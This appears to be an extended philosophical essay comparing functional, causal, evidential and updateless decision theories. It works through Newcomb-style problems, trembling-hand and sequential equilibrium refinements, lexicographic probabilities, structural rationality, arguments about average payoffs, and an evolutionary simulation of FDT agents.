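An FDT agent needs to know how the predictor works, while someone who only compares the payoffs inside a branch does not. MacAskill imagines a predictor who relies on a statistical pattern, expecting Scots to take one box in Newcomb's problem and English people to take two. This predictor doesn't run the agent's decision procedure, so on the most natural reading FDT recommends taking both boxes. MacAskill thinks this undermines the theory, because the appeal of one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor makes her predictions. Several commenters accept the recommendation because an English agent can't change nationality by taking one box.

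MacAskill adds that we could turn a mere correlation into a predictor by small steps, and that at some step FDT's recommendation would suddenly change. One reply is that any method of picking the better of two options can change its recommendation suddenly. For example, a traveller who books the cheaper of two hotels will switch as soon as its price rises above the other's.

MacAskill also doubts that there is always a fact about whether two systems run the same procedure. He describes a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever ours shows one. It does the same sums as ours in another notation if the sign means the opposite there, but computes something different if the sign means the same. A commenter answers that the two calculators correspond exactly, which is enough because an agent can ignore differences that don't matter to the problem. But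 as MacAskill points out, many physical processes can be matched to many procedures, so FDT's defenders still need a rule for which matches count.

### Planning an act and then doing it

The philosopher Brian Weatherson argues for the Single Choice Principle, which applies to problems in which the agent makes only one real choice, as the incumbent does. Under this principle, if it is rational to decide in advance to do X on reaching a certain point, then doing X must be rational when the agent gets there. The idea is that "What should I do if the rival enters?" and "The rival has entered, so what should I do?" are the same question.

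The principle alone doesn't determine what the incumbent should do. An incumbent can satisfy it by planning to fight and then fighting, or by planning to accommodate and then accommodating. But the principle does seem to conflict with Kavka's position that an agent can rationally form an intention it would be irrational to carry out. A defender of Kavka could reply that acquiring a disposition is a separate act with its own effects, like taking Parfit's drug, and isn't the same as deciding in advance what to do after entry.

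The Single Choice Principle also matters when plans tie in advance expected payoff. If the door never fails and there is no predictor, someone who plans only by that measure may adopt an instruction to leave the $1,000 in the side room for a single dollar. But if leaving the $1,000 would be irrational inside the room, the principle makes it irrational to plan to leave it. Someone who accepts the principle and thinks leaving the money would be irrational therefore needs more than advance expected payoff to decide which plans are rational.

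People who favour sticking to a plan reply that the two questions are about different things. Suppose again that f is 0 and that one rival in 1,000 enters regardless. Before entry, the incumbent compares a plan worth 1.998 with one worth 1, and all of the 1.998 comes from rivals who stay out. After entry, it compares 0 with 1. Only part of the plan is left by then, and the whole plan can have been good even if that part isn't. Weatherson can answer that the incumbent has learned only that a rival has entered, which the plan already provided for. But he acknowledges that breaking the principle doesn't expose anyone to a sure loss. The only objection to people who break it is that they are inconsistent, which they deny.

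Schwarz shows that some versions of CDT can also make it irrational to carry out a plan that would be a rational choice for someone choosing directly among plans. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, he considers an agent that faces Newcomb's problem and then bets on whether the prediction was right. If the agent thinks the predictor expected it to take one box, CDT can lead it to take one box and bet that the prediction was right, although it knows beforehand that taking both boxes and betting against the prediction would be better. Schwarz doesn't think this refutes CDT, because an agent should do as well as it can in its present situation and directly controls only its present choice. On his view, it should therefore treat its later choices like those of another person.

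In his posts on decision theory, Schwarz gives a further example in which choosing among plans gives worse advice than choosing an act. You can go through one of two doors. Behind the left door is a box with $7. Behind the right door are a black box and a white box, and you may take one. A psychologist has worked out which of these two you would take, and has put $10 in it and nothing in the other. You have no idea which box that is. If you treat her prediction as fixed, the plans "right door, black box" and "right door, white box" are each worth $5 on average, so the plan of taking the left door looks best at $7. But if you go through the right door, you will take the box she predicted and get $10.

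UDT avoids this mistake because it includes the psychologist's response in each plan's results, so it values both plans for the right door at $10. The example therefore counts against scoring plans while holding predictions fixed, but not against UDT's way of scoring them. Going left is a mistake because of what the person would have done in the other room, even though they never enter it.

*Coherent Care* describes an agent as a collection of related decisions held together by a continuing purpose, and rejects the idea that a decision problem is just a point at which someone must choose. If that description is right, Schwarz's advice to treat one's later choices like another person's leaves out the purpose that makes them the choices of a single agent. Schwarz can reply that a shared purpose doesn't give the agent control over a choice it has yet to make.

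## The view that small chances of error should break ties

If the door to the side room never fails and nobody predicts anything, a policy of taking the $1,000 has the same expected payoff in advance as a policy of leaving it for a single dollar, although taking it is better once inside the room. A compromise is to rank policies by their advance expected payoff and break ties by supposing that the door has a tiny chance of failing. Taking the $1,000 then wins, however small that chance is.

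When a perfect predictor stands at the entrance, the compromise implies, as UDT does, that the visitor should leave the money. The options differ in advance expected payoff, and the compromise uses the local standard only to break ties.

Game theorists have worked out several versions of this idea, which differ in who can err, how the errors are related, and whether the errors still count when players compare payoffs.

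### Selten's trembling hand

Selten (1975), in *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games*, introduced the trembling-hand test for equilibria. The test alters the game so that every player must make each available move with at least some small probability. In an equilibrium of the altered game, players do as well as they can given that everyone sometimes slips. An equilibrium of the original game passes the test if equilibria of the altered games approach it as the probabilities of slipping shrink towards zero.

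In the entry game, the incumbent gets 2 if the rival stays out. If the rival enters, the incumbent gets 1 by accommodating and 0 by fighting. Suppose a rival who means to stay out enters by mistake with probability e.

EU(accommodate) = 2 × (1 − e) + 1 × e

EU(fight) = 2 × (1 − e) + 0 × e

Accommodating is better by e, so this test rules out the equilibrium in which the incumbent plans to fight, as subgame perfection does. The calculation assumes that the rival can't read the incumbent's plan. If the rival could, the two plans would not be tied even without errors.

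Van Damme's *Refinements of Nash Equilibrium* (1991) presents trembles as a way to evaluate counterfactuals. Philosophers such as David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker evaluate "if the rival entered, the incumbent would accommodate" by considering the possible world most similar to ours in which the rival enters. A game with very rare errors serves as that world. We can construct it by giving up either the assumption that the players are perfectly rational, as Selten did, or the assumption that the game describes their situation correctly, and van Damme warns that the two approaches may lead to different outcomes.

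Suppose player 1 leaves the first dollar in the four-dollar game. If that was a slip, player 2 should still take the two dollars. But player 2 may suspect that player 1 has other aims and tends to leave money behind. If q is the probability that player 1 would also leave the three dollars, player 2 can expect 4q dollars from waiting, which is more than two dollars if q is above one half. Selten assumes that slips at different decisions are independent, so q stays close to zero. Van Damme sees no convincing argument that a player must go on trusting an opponent's rationality after watching the opponent act irrationally.

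Selten also allows for players' mistakes in carrying out their own plans. Suppose the commuter means to take the train but absent-mindedly drives one day in 10,000. Since the car park is full one morning in five, the garage plan is then better by an average of a twentieth of a cent a day. If errors can come only from other people or the environment, her two train plans still tie. For every unreached branch to count, we must therefore assume that agents sometimes fail to follow their own policies.

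### Sequential equilibrium

In 1982, David Kreps and Robert Wilson used errors more narrowly, to set a player's beliefs about how the game reached their move. Suppose a rival can enter a market with a cheap product or a luxury one, and the incumbent sees only that it has entered. The incumbent's decision doesn't start a subgame, because the incumbent doesn't know which product the rival chose. The incumbent needs a probability for each product, but if the rival was certain to stay out, both products had probability zero and Bayes' rule divides zero by zero.

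A sequential equilibrium consists of a plan for each player and a belief at each decision. As van Damme sets it out, the plans must be optimal given the beliefs at every decision, reached or not, and the beliefs must be consistent with the plans. Consistency means that some sequence of error-prone plans, each giving every move a positive probability, approaches the equilibrium plans and produces the beliefs in the limit:

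belief that one is in situation x = limit of P(x) ÷ P(any situation the player can't tell apart from x, including x)

If the rival mistakenly enters with the cheap product with probability e1 and with the luxury product with probability e2, then an incumbent who sees entry believes the product is the cheap one with probability e1 ÷ (e1 + e2). If the first mistake is nine times as common as the second, this belief is 90%, and it stays at 90% as both mistakes become rarer in that ratio. The definition requires only that some suitable sequence exists, so a belief of 10% would be just as consistent.

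The errors produce the beliefs but don't enter the payoff comparison, so some ties remain. *Structural Rationality in Dynamic Games* (Siniscalchi 2022) gives an example, stated here in dollars. Ann can stop and get $2, or continue. If she continues, Bob can stop, which gives her x, or continue, which lets her get $4. She is certain that Bob would stop. If x is $2, stopping and continuing both meet the optimality condition. But if Bob continues by mistake with probability e, continuing is worth 2 + 2e dollars to Ann, so it is better than stopping under a test that keeps the errors.

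If x is $1.90, continuing is worth $1.90 + $2.10e, which is more than $2 only if e is above about 4.8%. An error rate that shrinks to zero eventually falls below that level, so Ann should stop. Vanishing errors can therefore decide between options only if the options have equal advance expected payoffs.

### Lexicographic probabilities

A draft of *Structural Rationality in Dynamic Games* (Siniscalchi 2018) quotes Kreps and Wilson's explanation of how a player forms beliefs after a surprise. The player starts with a primary hypothesis about how others will play, tries a "second most likely hypothesis" if events rule out the first, and then a third.

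Lawrence Blume, Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel based a theory of choice on such lists in 1991. Their agent has several probability distributions in a fixed order. It compares two policies by their expected payoffs under the first distribution, moves to the second only if the policies tie, and so on down the list. This method is called lexicographic because dictionaries order words the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match.

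In the side room case, the first distribution could treat the door as certain to work and the second could treat it as certain to fail. Taking and leaving are tied under the first distribution, and taking is better under the second if t is below $1,000. The agent doesn't need to specify how often the door fails.

In return, the agent has to accept that no payoff further down the list can compensate for a loss higher up. It would refuse to give up one cent at the front desk for a billion dollars in the side room. This violates a standard continuity condition of expected utility theory, which rules out payoffs that are infinitely more important than others. The agent may also need definite opinions about very unlikely events. Siniscalchi (2026), in *Foundations for Structural Preferences*, points out that the version Blume and colleagues emphasise, in which no possibility is irrelevant, settles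 the relative likelihood of any two events.

### Two branches and two error rates

Suppose policy A is better than policy B by 1 in one unreached branch, B is better than A by 3 in another, and the two policies are otherwise identical. Errors lead to the first branch with probability e1 and to the second with probability e2, whichever policy the agent has.

EU(A) − EU(B) = e1 × 1 − e2 × 3

Policy A is better only if e2 ÷ e1 is below 1/3. The table shows several ways both errors can become rarer as e approaches zero.

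| e1 | e2 | e2 ÷ e1 | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| e | e² | Falls to zero | A, once e is below 1/3 |
| e | e ÷ 4 | 1/4 | A |
| e | e ÷ 3 | 1/3 | Neither |
| e | e | 1 | B |
| e² | e | Grows without limit | B |

In every row, both probabilities approach zero. Knowing that errors are vanishingly rare therefore doesn't tell us which policy is better.

An agent that can choose each instruction separately can avoid the problem by following A in the first branch and B in the second. This combined policy beats both A and B at any error rates. The ratio matters when one choice settles what happens in both branches. It also matters when we compare two existing theories that lead to bad choices in different unreached branches, since neither theory produces the combined policy.

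Siniscalchi describes a car maker with a choice of the first kind. It is virtually certain that neither battery cars nor fuel-cell cars will be viable. A subsidy covers the research costs of the first technology the firm explores, but exploring the second costs extra. Suppose the firm will explore only one, and either would bring the same profit if it worked. In one sequence of errors, batteries work with probability 1/(k + 1) and fuel cells with probability 1/(k + 1)², where k grows without limit. At k = 9, these are 10% and 1%, so batteries are the better choice. A second sequence swaps the two probabilities and makes fuel cells better. Both sequences are consistent with the firm's beliefs, so those beliefs don't determine which plan is better.

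Beliefs can sometimes determine the ratio. Suppose the firm thinks that fuel cells can work only if batteries do, and that if batteries work, fuel cells have an even chance of working too. Batteries are then twice as likely to work as fuel cells in the limit of every sequence that fits these beliefs, even though both probabilities approach zero. If A's branch were twice as likely as B's in this way, e2 ÷ e1 would approach 1/2 and B would win.

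If the beliefs don't fix the ratio and the combined policy isn't available, both A and B can pass Selten's test. *The Existence of Perfect Equilibrium in Discontinuous Games* describes the test as requiring "at least one perturbed model of low-probability errors", and A does better under some such models and B under others. If a lexicographic agent's list settles the odds, the agent gets an answer, but that answer depends on which list was chosen.

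### A predictor whose errors depend on the policy

So far, each error has been equally likely whatever the agent's policy. Game theorists usually assume this. Van Damme excludes any correlation between players' actions that the rules don't explicitly allow, and Siniscalchi evaluates all of a player's strategies with the same error probabilities. But a predictor may be more likely to misjudge some agents than others.

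In the version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, two policies take only box B when it is full. When box B is empty, the first policy takes both boxes and the second still takes only box B. The two policies tie if the predictor is perfect. Now suppose the predictor mistakenly leaves box B empty with probability e1 for agents with the first policy and e2 for agents with the second.

EU(first policy) = 1,000,000 − 999,000 × e1

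EU(second policy) = 1,000,000 − 1,000,000 × e2

The first policy is better if the error rates are equal, but the second is better if e1 is more than about 0.1% larger than e2. This could happen if the predictor looks for signs of willingness to take both boxes and finds slightly more of them in agents who would take both when box B is empty. If she wrongly leaves the box empty for 101 in a million agents with the first policy and 100 in a million with the second, the second policy earns about 90 cents more on average.

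Under the tie-breaker, an agent who finds box B empty should then leave the $1,000 and get nothing. Making both errors rarer in the same proportion doesn't change this. Only the $1,000 difference inside the branch counts when the error rates are equal. The loss of the million also counts if they differ, so a very small difference can outweigh the $1,000.

With perfect prediction, the two policies have the same advance ranking. This predictor responds to them differently only if she can err, so the tie-breaker has to include a theory of how she errs. That is true even if, as a defender of the compromise might say, she is responding to the policy and such responses belong in the advance ranking.

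### Structural rationality

Siniscalchi proposes a standard that doesn't require a single error model. A player begins with beliefs about the others at each of her decisions, including those she is certain the others' play will rule out. An admissible error model is a sequence of probabilities over the others' strategies that gives their play some chance of allowing each of her decisions and approaches her beliefs at each one. A strategy is structurally rational if, under some admissible error model, no other strategy has a higher expected payoff at the outset. It fails if another strategy, or a random mixture of strategies, eventually does better under every admissible model.

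In the side room, taking is the only structurally rational choice if t is below $1,000. For the car maker whose beliefs do not determine the ratio, exploring only batteries and exploring only fuel cells are not comparable. The commuter's two train plans remain tied because this standard covers surprises from other people or the environment, but not a player's own slips.

In an earlier draft of *Structural Rationality in Dynamic Games*, Siniscalchi (2020) compared strategies two at a time. In one of his examples, three options each pay $3 if nobody errs, but one of two rare errors may occur. Left pays $2 after the first error and $1 after the second, Right pays $1 after the first and $2 after the second, and Centre pays $1.40 after either. Centre does at least as well as Left only if the second error is at least 1.5 times as likely as the first, and at least as well as Right only if the first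 is at least 1.5 times as likely as the second. These conditions cannot both hold, so no error model makes Centre best. The draft still allowed Centre, because the error model used to compare it with Left could differ from the one used to compare it with Right. The published definition requires the same model for every comparison, so it excludes Centre.

Siniscalchi proves that a structurally rational strategy is also optimal at every decision it doesn't rule out, given the player's beliefs there. The converse can fail because he evaluates strategies from the outset. In another example from the 2020 draft, Ann can stop and get $2, or look for a signal about Bob's move. She is certain Bob will play d, in which case looking also pays $2. If he errs, he is equally likely to play a, b or c. After a or b, Ann has a decision to make, and her best choice pays $3 in one case and $1 in the other.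 Those average $2, the same as stopping. But after c she gets $1 and has nothing to decide. Evaluated from the outset, looking therefore pays an average of $1.67 if Bob errs, so she should stop.

Oddly, the ranking can depend on whether the tree includes points where a player has only one move. Suppose Ann can stop and get nothing, or continue. She is certain that Bob would then also give her nothing, but he might give her $1 by mistake. If the tree includes a last point where Ann's only move is to collect the dollar, she must continue, because every admissible error model gives that point some chance. If we delete the point, stopping is also structurally rational. Siniscalchi suggests disregarding points with only one move. The ranking then no longer depends on how we draw the tree, but Ann is allowed to turn down a free chance of a dollar.

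### How a bet can reveal beliefs about an unreached branch

Siniscalchi wanted a standard under which an experimenter could find out what people believe about situations that don't arise. In his main example, Ann can stay out, which gives her and Bob 2 each, or go in. If she goes in, each chooses B or S without seeing the other's choice. Ann gets 3 and Bob 1 if both choose B, Ann gets 1 and Bob 3 if both choose S, and both get nothing if their choices differ. In one equilibrium, Ann stays out because she expects that both of them would choose S if she went in. An experimenter can't learn by watching whether Bob would expect her to choose S, because she never goes in.

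In the 2020 draft, Bob chooses between two side payments before Ann moves. One pays 1 if she goes in and chooses S, and the other pays a fixed amount p if she goes in. Neither pays anything if she stays out. At the end, a fair coin decides whether Bob gets his payoff from the game or the side payment. Let e be Bob's probability that Ann goes in, and π his probability that she chooses S if she goes in.

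Value of betting on S = ½ × e × π

Value of the fixed amount = ½ × e × p

If e is zero, the bet and the fixed amount are both worth nothing, so Bob can choose the fixed amount even if he is certain that Ann would choose S. If e is above zero, he prefers the bet exactly when π is above p, whatever the size of e, because both payments depend on reaching the same branch. A structurally rational Bob chooses as if e were above zero, so if he bets on S when p is 0.8, he thinks S is at least 80% likely. The experimenter can see this choice even though Ann stays out.

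Ann's beliefs about Bob are harder to elicit because, if she stays out, Bob never makes the choice she would bet on. The published version therefore asks every player to report a full plan. The experimenter picks one player at random to play for real and carries out the others' reported plans. The chosen player is equally likely to receive the game payoff, the payoff from a bet on the others' reports, or a small bonus for acting consistently with their own report. The experimenter always sees the reports, so every bet on them can be settled. Siniscalchi proves that structurally rational players report plans consistent with how they play, and that their bets give correct bounds on their beliefs.

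Bob's belief about the branch can depend on why Ann entered it. If she goes in voluntarily, she gives up a certain 2, so Bob may infer that she is aiming for 3 and will choose B. He can't infer this if the experimenter sends her in. Making Ann go in now and then, as a real error, may therefore change the belief that the experimenter wanted to measure.

For the side payments to measure Bob's beliefs, he must also care about extremely unlikely events. If he ignores such events, he may choose at random, and the experimenter will mistake his choice for evidence of what he believes. Siniscalchi acknowledges that forcing people to choose can produce spurious observations when neither option is strictly better for them.

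### Whether the errors are real

Defenders of trembles can say that no real branch has a probability of exactly zero. In *Games of Perfect Information (1981)*, Robert Rosenthal poses a hypothetical choice in which one player can rely on another to act sensibly. If the second player does, the first gets a million and the second gains too. Even when Rosenthal described the second player as very sensible, the people he asked always named some amount below a million that they would take instead. He concluded that nobody can anticipate other players' moves with certainty.

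If that is right, the side room's tie comes from an idealised description of the door. But then it is unclear why errors should only break ties. If Bob really continues by mistake 5% of the time, Ann should continue when x is $1.90, because continuing is worth about $2.005. She would stop under a method that lets the chance of error shrink to zero. Real errors should therefore be included in the advance expected payoff at their actual rates.

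Defenders can reply that vanishingly small chances of error represent real errors that are too rare to measure. This works for the side room, where any failure rate favours the same policy. It also works if one policy is at least as good as another in every unreached branch and better in at least one that an error could reach, provided that the error rates don't depend on the policy. In these cases, defenders can rank the policies without knowing how often each error happens.

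The reply fails for policies A and B. If both errors are too rare to measure, their ratio is usually unknown too. We can choose an error model, but then our assumptions about mistakes determine which policy wins. Someone who prefers B can assume the two errors are equally likely, and someone who prefers A can assume the second is ten times rarer.

We could also leave the tie unbroken. Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens took a position of this kind in 1986. According to van Damme, they thought it too restrictive to require a theory of rationality to specify a unique choice in every contingency, and proposed assessing sets of strategies instead. In some games, the strategies in such a set all lead to the same outcome but differ in what they prescribe in branches that are never reached. Two theories could then disagree about an unreached branch without either being mistaken.

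## From which standpoint, and over which problems, payoff should be averaged

Trembles break ties in expected payoff calculated in advance, but people who judge each choice at the point where the agent makes it don't accept that average as the standard. A game with a single box shows how much it matters when we measure payoff.

### A box that holds $1 or $100

A predictor puts either $1 or $100 in a transparent box, and the agent can take the money or leave it. If the predictor foresees that the agent would take $1 if they found it, she puts in $1 with 99% probability and $100 with 1% probability. If she foresees that the agent would leave $1, she puts in $100 with 99% probability and $1 with 1% probability. CDT and EDT agents always take the money, because they can see how much there is. FDT and UDT agents leave the money if it is $1 and take it if it is $100.

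EU(always take) = 0.99 × $1 + 0.01 × $100 = $1.99

EU(leave $1, take $100) = 0.99 × $100 + 0.01 × $0 = $99

| Policy | If the box holds $1 | If the box holds $100 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take | Gets $1 (99% of the time) | Gets $100 (1%) | $1.99 |
| Leave $1, take $100 | Gets nothing (1%) | Gets $100 (99%) | $99 |

Takers get a dollar more than leavers when both find $1, and the same amount when both find $100. But takers average $97.01 less overall, because 99% of them find $1, compared with 1% of leavers. If both kinds of agent found $1 half the time, takers would average $50.50 and leavers $50. The ranking therefore depends on whether we average both policies over the same mix of boxes or average each over the mix it gets from the predictor.

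If the predictor's method of filling the box never failed, leavers would never find $1, just as nobody who would leave the $1,000 enters the side room when the predictor there is perfect. But leaving is better, judged in advance, as long as the method works more than about 50.3% of the time.

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, show which part of FDT matters in problems of this kind. They compare the theories by what each one averages:

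EDT: E[U | act, observation]

CDT: E[U | do(act), observation]

FDT: E[U | do(rule)]

Here E[U | ...] is the average payoff given whatever follows the bar, and do() means fixing something from outside and changing only what it affects. FDT differs from CDT in choosing a whole decision rule without using the observation, and in treating logical consequences as effects. In the transparent Newcomb problem, only the first difference matters. A version of CDT that chose a rule without using the observation would also take only box B, though it would still defect against its twin in a prisoner's dilemma. By the same reasoning, it would leave the $1 here. So the dispute over this box is about whether an agent should use what it has seen when it chooses.

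### Measuring before or after the agent looks

Those who measure payoff after the agent has looked point out that an agent facing $1 can have only $1 or nothing, since leaving the dollar won't get it the $100. They also say that a fair comparison needs agents in the same situation with the same options. They count three problems here: finding $1, finding $100, and being about to look with a chance to bind oneself first. FDT doesn't beat EDT in any of them. In the third, an EDT agent would bind itself to leave $1 and would average $99 too.

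Defenders of FDT add a fourth and a fifth problem. In the fourth, the agent is about to look and can't bind itself. In the fifth, it learns the rules only after it has seen the money. An EDT agent averages $1.99 in both, and an FDT agent averages $99. FDT's defenders compare preferring taking because it does better when the box holds $1 to preferring a bet that wins on a six over one that wins on any other number, because the die might show a six. But that comparison assumes the agent bets before the roll. Someone who could bet after seeing a six would bet on six, and the two sides disagree about whether the agent is more like this person or someone who bets before the roll.

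Another objection is that an agent that had never heard of this predictor might instead have met one who rewards takers, so we shouldn't average over this game alone just because we know it is coming. Defenders of FDT reply that a policy can depend on the rules, so the agent can leave the $1 under these rules and take it under the opposite ones. An FDT agent would also take the dollar from a box that the predictor had filled with somebody else in mind. The reply works as long as the agent learns the true rules. If someone might lie to the agent about them, the best policy depends on how likely each kind of game is.

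### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers have long cited average payoffs to tease two-boxers, asking why they aren't rich if they're so smart. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis replied for the two-boxers that they never had a choice about whether to have a million, because there was no million to be had when they chose. He wrote that "the riches were reserved for the irrational", and quoted Gibbard and Harper's moral that if a good predictor richly rewards predicted irrationality, then irrationality will be richly rewarded.

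Lewis then concluded that one-boxers didn't have to accept even this moral. Suppose a predictor announces that she will leave a million only for people she expects to do what EDT calls irrational. If EDT calls taking one box irrational, one-boxers will find the million, so taking one box is the best news and EDT recommends it. The same contradiction follows if EDT calls taking both boxes irrational. If EDT is indifferent, she never leaves a million, so taking both is better by $1,000 and EDT isn't indifferent. An EDT agent therefore can't expect a predictor to reward irrationality richly enough to outweigh everything else. Two-boxers can consistently say that their poverty proves nothing, and one-boxers can consistently deny it, which Lewis called a standoff. *Richness and rationality* (2018) also concludes that the argument ends in deadlock.

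In the game with $1 or $100, where the agent can see the money, EDT agents are the ones who end up poor. A defender of EDT who criticizes two-boxers for ending up poor in the original Newcomb problem has to give Lewis's answer here, that no $100 was available to an agent who found $1. MacDermott and colleagues make a similar point when they raise this criticism against both CDT and EDT in the transparent Newcomb problem.

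*Riches and Rationality* (Gallow 2021) presents the argument as a conversation between Erica, who takes one box, and Chloe, who takes both. In an earlier version of the paper, Erica says that long-run riches are evidence of rationality if people repeatedly face the same choice and choose the same way. Chloe objects that Erica is comparing people who had different opportunities. The box with $1 or $100 shows why they might disagree about what "the same choice" means. Takers get richer over a long run of boxes that all hold $1, but leavers get richer over a long run of games in which the predictor fills the box anew each time.

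In the published version, Chloe concludes that long-run wealth creation, rather than wealth, is the sign of rationality. On a simple reading, an act creates whatever it adds to what the agent would otherwise have had. Taking $1 then creates a dollar and leaving it creates nothing, no matter how many people who leave it go home with $100. This reading gives Chloe the verdict she wants because it doesn't count the contents of the box as part of what the agent created, and Erica would dispute that exclusion.

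### Success-first decision theories

In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Greene (2018) defends a way of testing theories that would make the taunt count against CDT. He compares a decision theorist to a pharmaceutical scientist who varies the medicine and observes the patients. The decision theorist's experiments are imaginary, and their results follow from the description of the problem. First we describe what the agent believes. Then we imagine a situation in which those beliefs are accurate, so that mistaken beliefs can't affect the results. Finally we work out how well people do on average.

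The result depends on what we vary. If we vary the act in Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more, but if we vary the decision theory that people follow, those whose theory tells them to take one box usually get the million. Greene thinks that one-boxers and two-boxers who care about causes disagree about which of these experiments to run, and that arguments over how to define expected utility distract from that disagreement.

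He would vary the theory. False beliefs, weak abilities and bad luck can keep people from their goals, but he finds it odd that rationality should be a further hindrance. He also rejects the complaint that the predictor rewards irrationality, because she rewards people she expects to take one box, whatever their reasons. In his view, someone who thinks the most effective act is always rational should accept that rational people sometimes end up poorer.

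Greene is encouraged by the work of the economist Thomas Schelling. Suppose two people in separate rooms each name heads or tails, and both win a prize if they match. Standard game theory gives no reason to favour either word, so it recommends choosing at random, which works half the time. Most people say "heads" and match much more often. Schelling held that the best rule anyone can find for such a game is rational, whatever its justification. *How to not do decision theory backwards* likewise denies that intuitions about the right answer in a case directly justify a theory.

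Existing theories don't fully meet Greene's standard. Edward McClennen's resolute chooser sticks to plans it has actually made, so it takes both boxes if nobody told it about the prediction in time. Christopher Meacham's agent follows the policy it would have chosen from the beliefs it had before any evidence. A causal version of this agent takes one box only if those beliefs give at least a 0.1% chance that the prediction is still to come. Greene doubts that such a chance has a definite value. He suggests that FDT might solve this problem.

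Yet Greene's test and FDT can disagree. His experiment starts when the agent could first adopt a theory. If the predictor filled the box before the agent was born, the agent's theory can't affect its contents, and Greene says that an experiment on the prediction would then test whatever produced the agent. In the game with $1 or $100, an experiment that starts after the box is filled would favour taking the $1. FDT would still recommend leaving it if the predictor had worked out what the agent's procedure would return.

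Other critics deny that a successful way of choosing makes each choice rational. Gauthier, one of the theorists Greene builds on, argued that rational people must act morally. Parfit tries to refute this in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001), noting that Gauthier concedes that acting morally may be worse for us and that we may know it. Someone who shares Parfit's doubts can accept all of Greene's results as facts about which theory it is best to have. Greene's experiments can't show that we should vary theories instead of acts, since we have to decide that before we run them.

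### Whether payoff can compare FDT with CDT

Some critics say that no experiment of this kind can rank FDT against CDT, because the two theories define an agent differently. CDT treats the agent as one physical person, while FDT treats it as a procedure that several people or machines may carry out at once. When psychological twins play a prisoner's dilemma, FDT in effect treats both players as the same agent and recommends cooperating. The critics conclude that FDT and CDT are solving different problems, and they compare the theories to two utilitarians who agree about everything except which beings are conscious. The utilitarians will often recommend different acts, but we learn nothing about ethics from their disagreement.

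The critics also imagine a "genetic decision theory" that treats everyone with the same genes as one agent. Identical twins who follow it cooperate with each other and do better than twins who follow CDT, but nobody would conclude from this that an agent is a set of genes.

One reply is that the genetic theory can be tested, because it implies that twins choose alike. Suppose that mutual cooperation pays each player 7, mutual defection pays each 4, and a lone defector gets 10 while the other player gets 1. Someone who follows the genetic theory will cooperate with a twin who follows CDT. The twin will defect, contrary to the theory, and the cooperator will get 1 instead of 4. Two copies of a program given the same input do choose alike, so FDT passes this test.

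The critics agree that the genetic theory describes twins badly, but they say we should reject it for that inaccuracy and that the payoffs add nothing. They also argue that there is no neutral way to score the theories, because each has its own definition of expected payoff. This seems too strong, since we can count the money each person takes home without deciding what an agent is. FDT twins take home 7 each, and CDT twins take home 4. But the count can't persuade a CDT agent who already knows about its copy and still thinks that only the effects of its own act should guide it.

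The objection is even weaker for the box with $1 or $100. As MacDermott and colleagues point out for the transparent Newcomb problem, the causal diagram is the same whether we think of the agent as a person or as a procedure. A version of CDT that ignored the observation would earn the same $99 as FDT. The $97.01 difference comes from when each theory evaluates the choice, so someone who accepts the critics' argument about twins still has to explain that difference.

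### FDT in an evolutionary simulation

In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) looked for evidence, instead of philosophical argument, about whether FDT does better. In his simulation, agents play a game many times and earn points. After each generation, the program copies 1% of the agents, selecting high earners more often, and removes 1%, selecting low earners more often. It also gives 0.1% of the population a random new type. Topper left out EDT, which he considered flawed and unpopular.

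The first game is a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used above. The players are FDT agents, unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors, with the defectors standing in for CDT agents. Before choosing, each player gets a signal about the other's type that is right 90% of the time. With equal numbers of each type, FDT agents cooperate only if they get a signal that the other player is an FDT agent. They average 6.8 points in the first generation, compared with 6.1 for defectors and 3.1 for cooperators, and go on to take over the population.

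Topper then varied the conditions. When the signal was right 60% of the time or less, FDT agents always defected and spread no faster than CDT agents. At about 65%, they started to win. FDT agents also did well in six runs with random payoffs. When CDT agents began with about 90% of the population, FDT still won, but only because random changes of type kept adding FDT agents. Without those changes, the ratio of CDT to FDT agents stayed around nine to one.

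An agent that simply cooperated with anyone who gave the FDT signal would have earned the same points, so this game tests behaviour more than the reasoning behind it. EDT agents who could recognise one another might well have cooperated too.

The second game is the transparent Newcomb problem. Box A always holds a low reward and box B may hold a high one. If p is the predictor's accuracy, the two policies have these averages:

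EU(take only B when both are full) = p × high + (1 − p) × low

EU(take both) = (1 − p) × (high + low) + p × low

Topper set the high reward at 10,000, the low reward at 1,000 and the accuracy at 99%. Taking only box B then averages 9,910 and taking both boxes averages 1,100, so FDT's quick victory could be predicted from these numbers without running the program. Taking only box B is better whenever high ÷ low is above p ÷ (2p − 1), where p is the accuracy. At 99% accuracy the high reward needs to be only about 1% larger than the low one, but at 60% it must be more than three times as large. FDT quickly took over in three of six runs with random rewards and accuracy.

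In these two games, the payoffs determine whether FDT wins or ties, but they can't make CDT win. FDT agents choose the policy with the higher average payoff, while CDT agents always defect or take both boxes. If the other player in the prisoner's dilemma has an 80% chance of making the same choice as the agent, cooperating is worth 5.8 and defecting 5.2. If a lone defector got 15 instead of 10, defecting would be worth 6.2, and FDT agents would defect too. Topper describes this as FDT never doing worse than CDT, which holds in games where others respond to what an agent would do and the FDT agent knows how they respond. Both Topper and MacDermott and colleagues say that nobody yet has a method for learning such logical connections from data, so Topper had to write them into the program.

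In the third game, every player guesses a number from 0 to 100, trying to hit two-thirds of the average guess. A third of the players guess at random, a third follow CDT and a third follow FDT. Topper's CDT agents leave other CDT agents out of their calculation and guess 23.68. The FDT agents assume that all FDT agents will guess alike and choose 21.05, which is exactly two-thirds of the expected average. Each player scores one divided by their error, up to a limit of 1,000 points, so a miss of 0.1 earns 10 points and a miss of 2.6 earns about 0.4. The population settles at roughly 78% FDT and 22% CDT.

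FDT's advantage here depends on how Topper programmed CDT, and he grants that his CDT agents reason rather shallowly. A CDT agent can expect other players to guess the same number without thinking that its own guess affects theirs. If everyone except the random players guessed 20, the expected average would be 30, and 20 would be exactly right. A CDT agent that expected this would guess 20 and do as well as an FDT agent.

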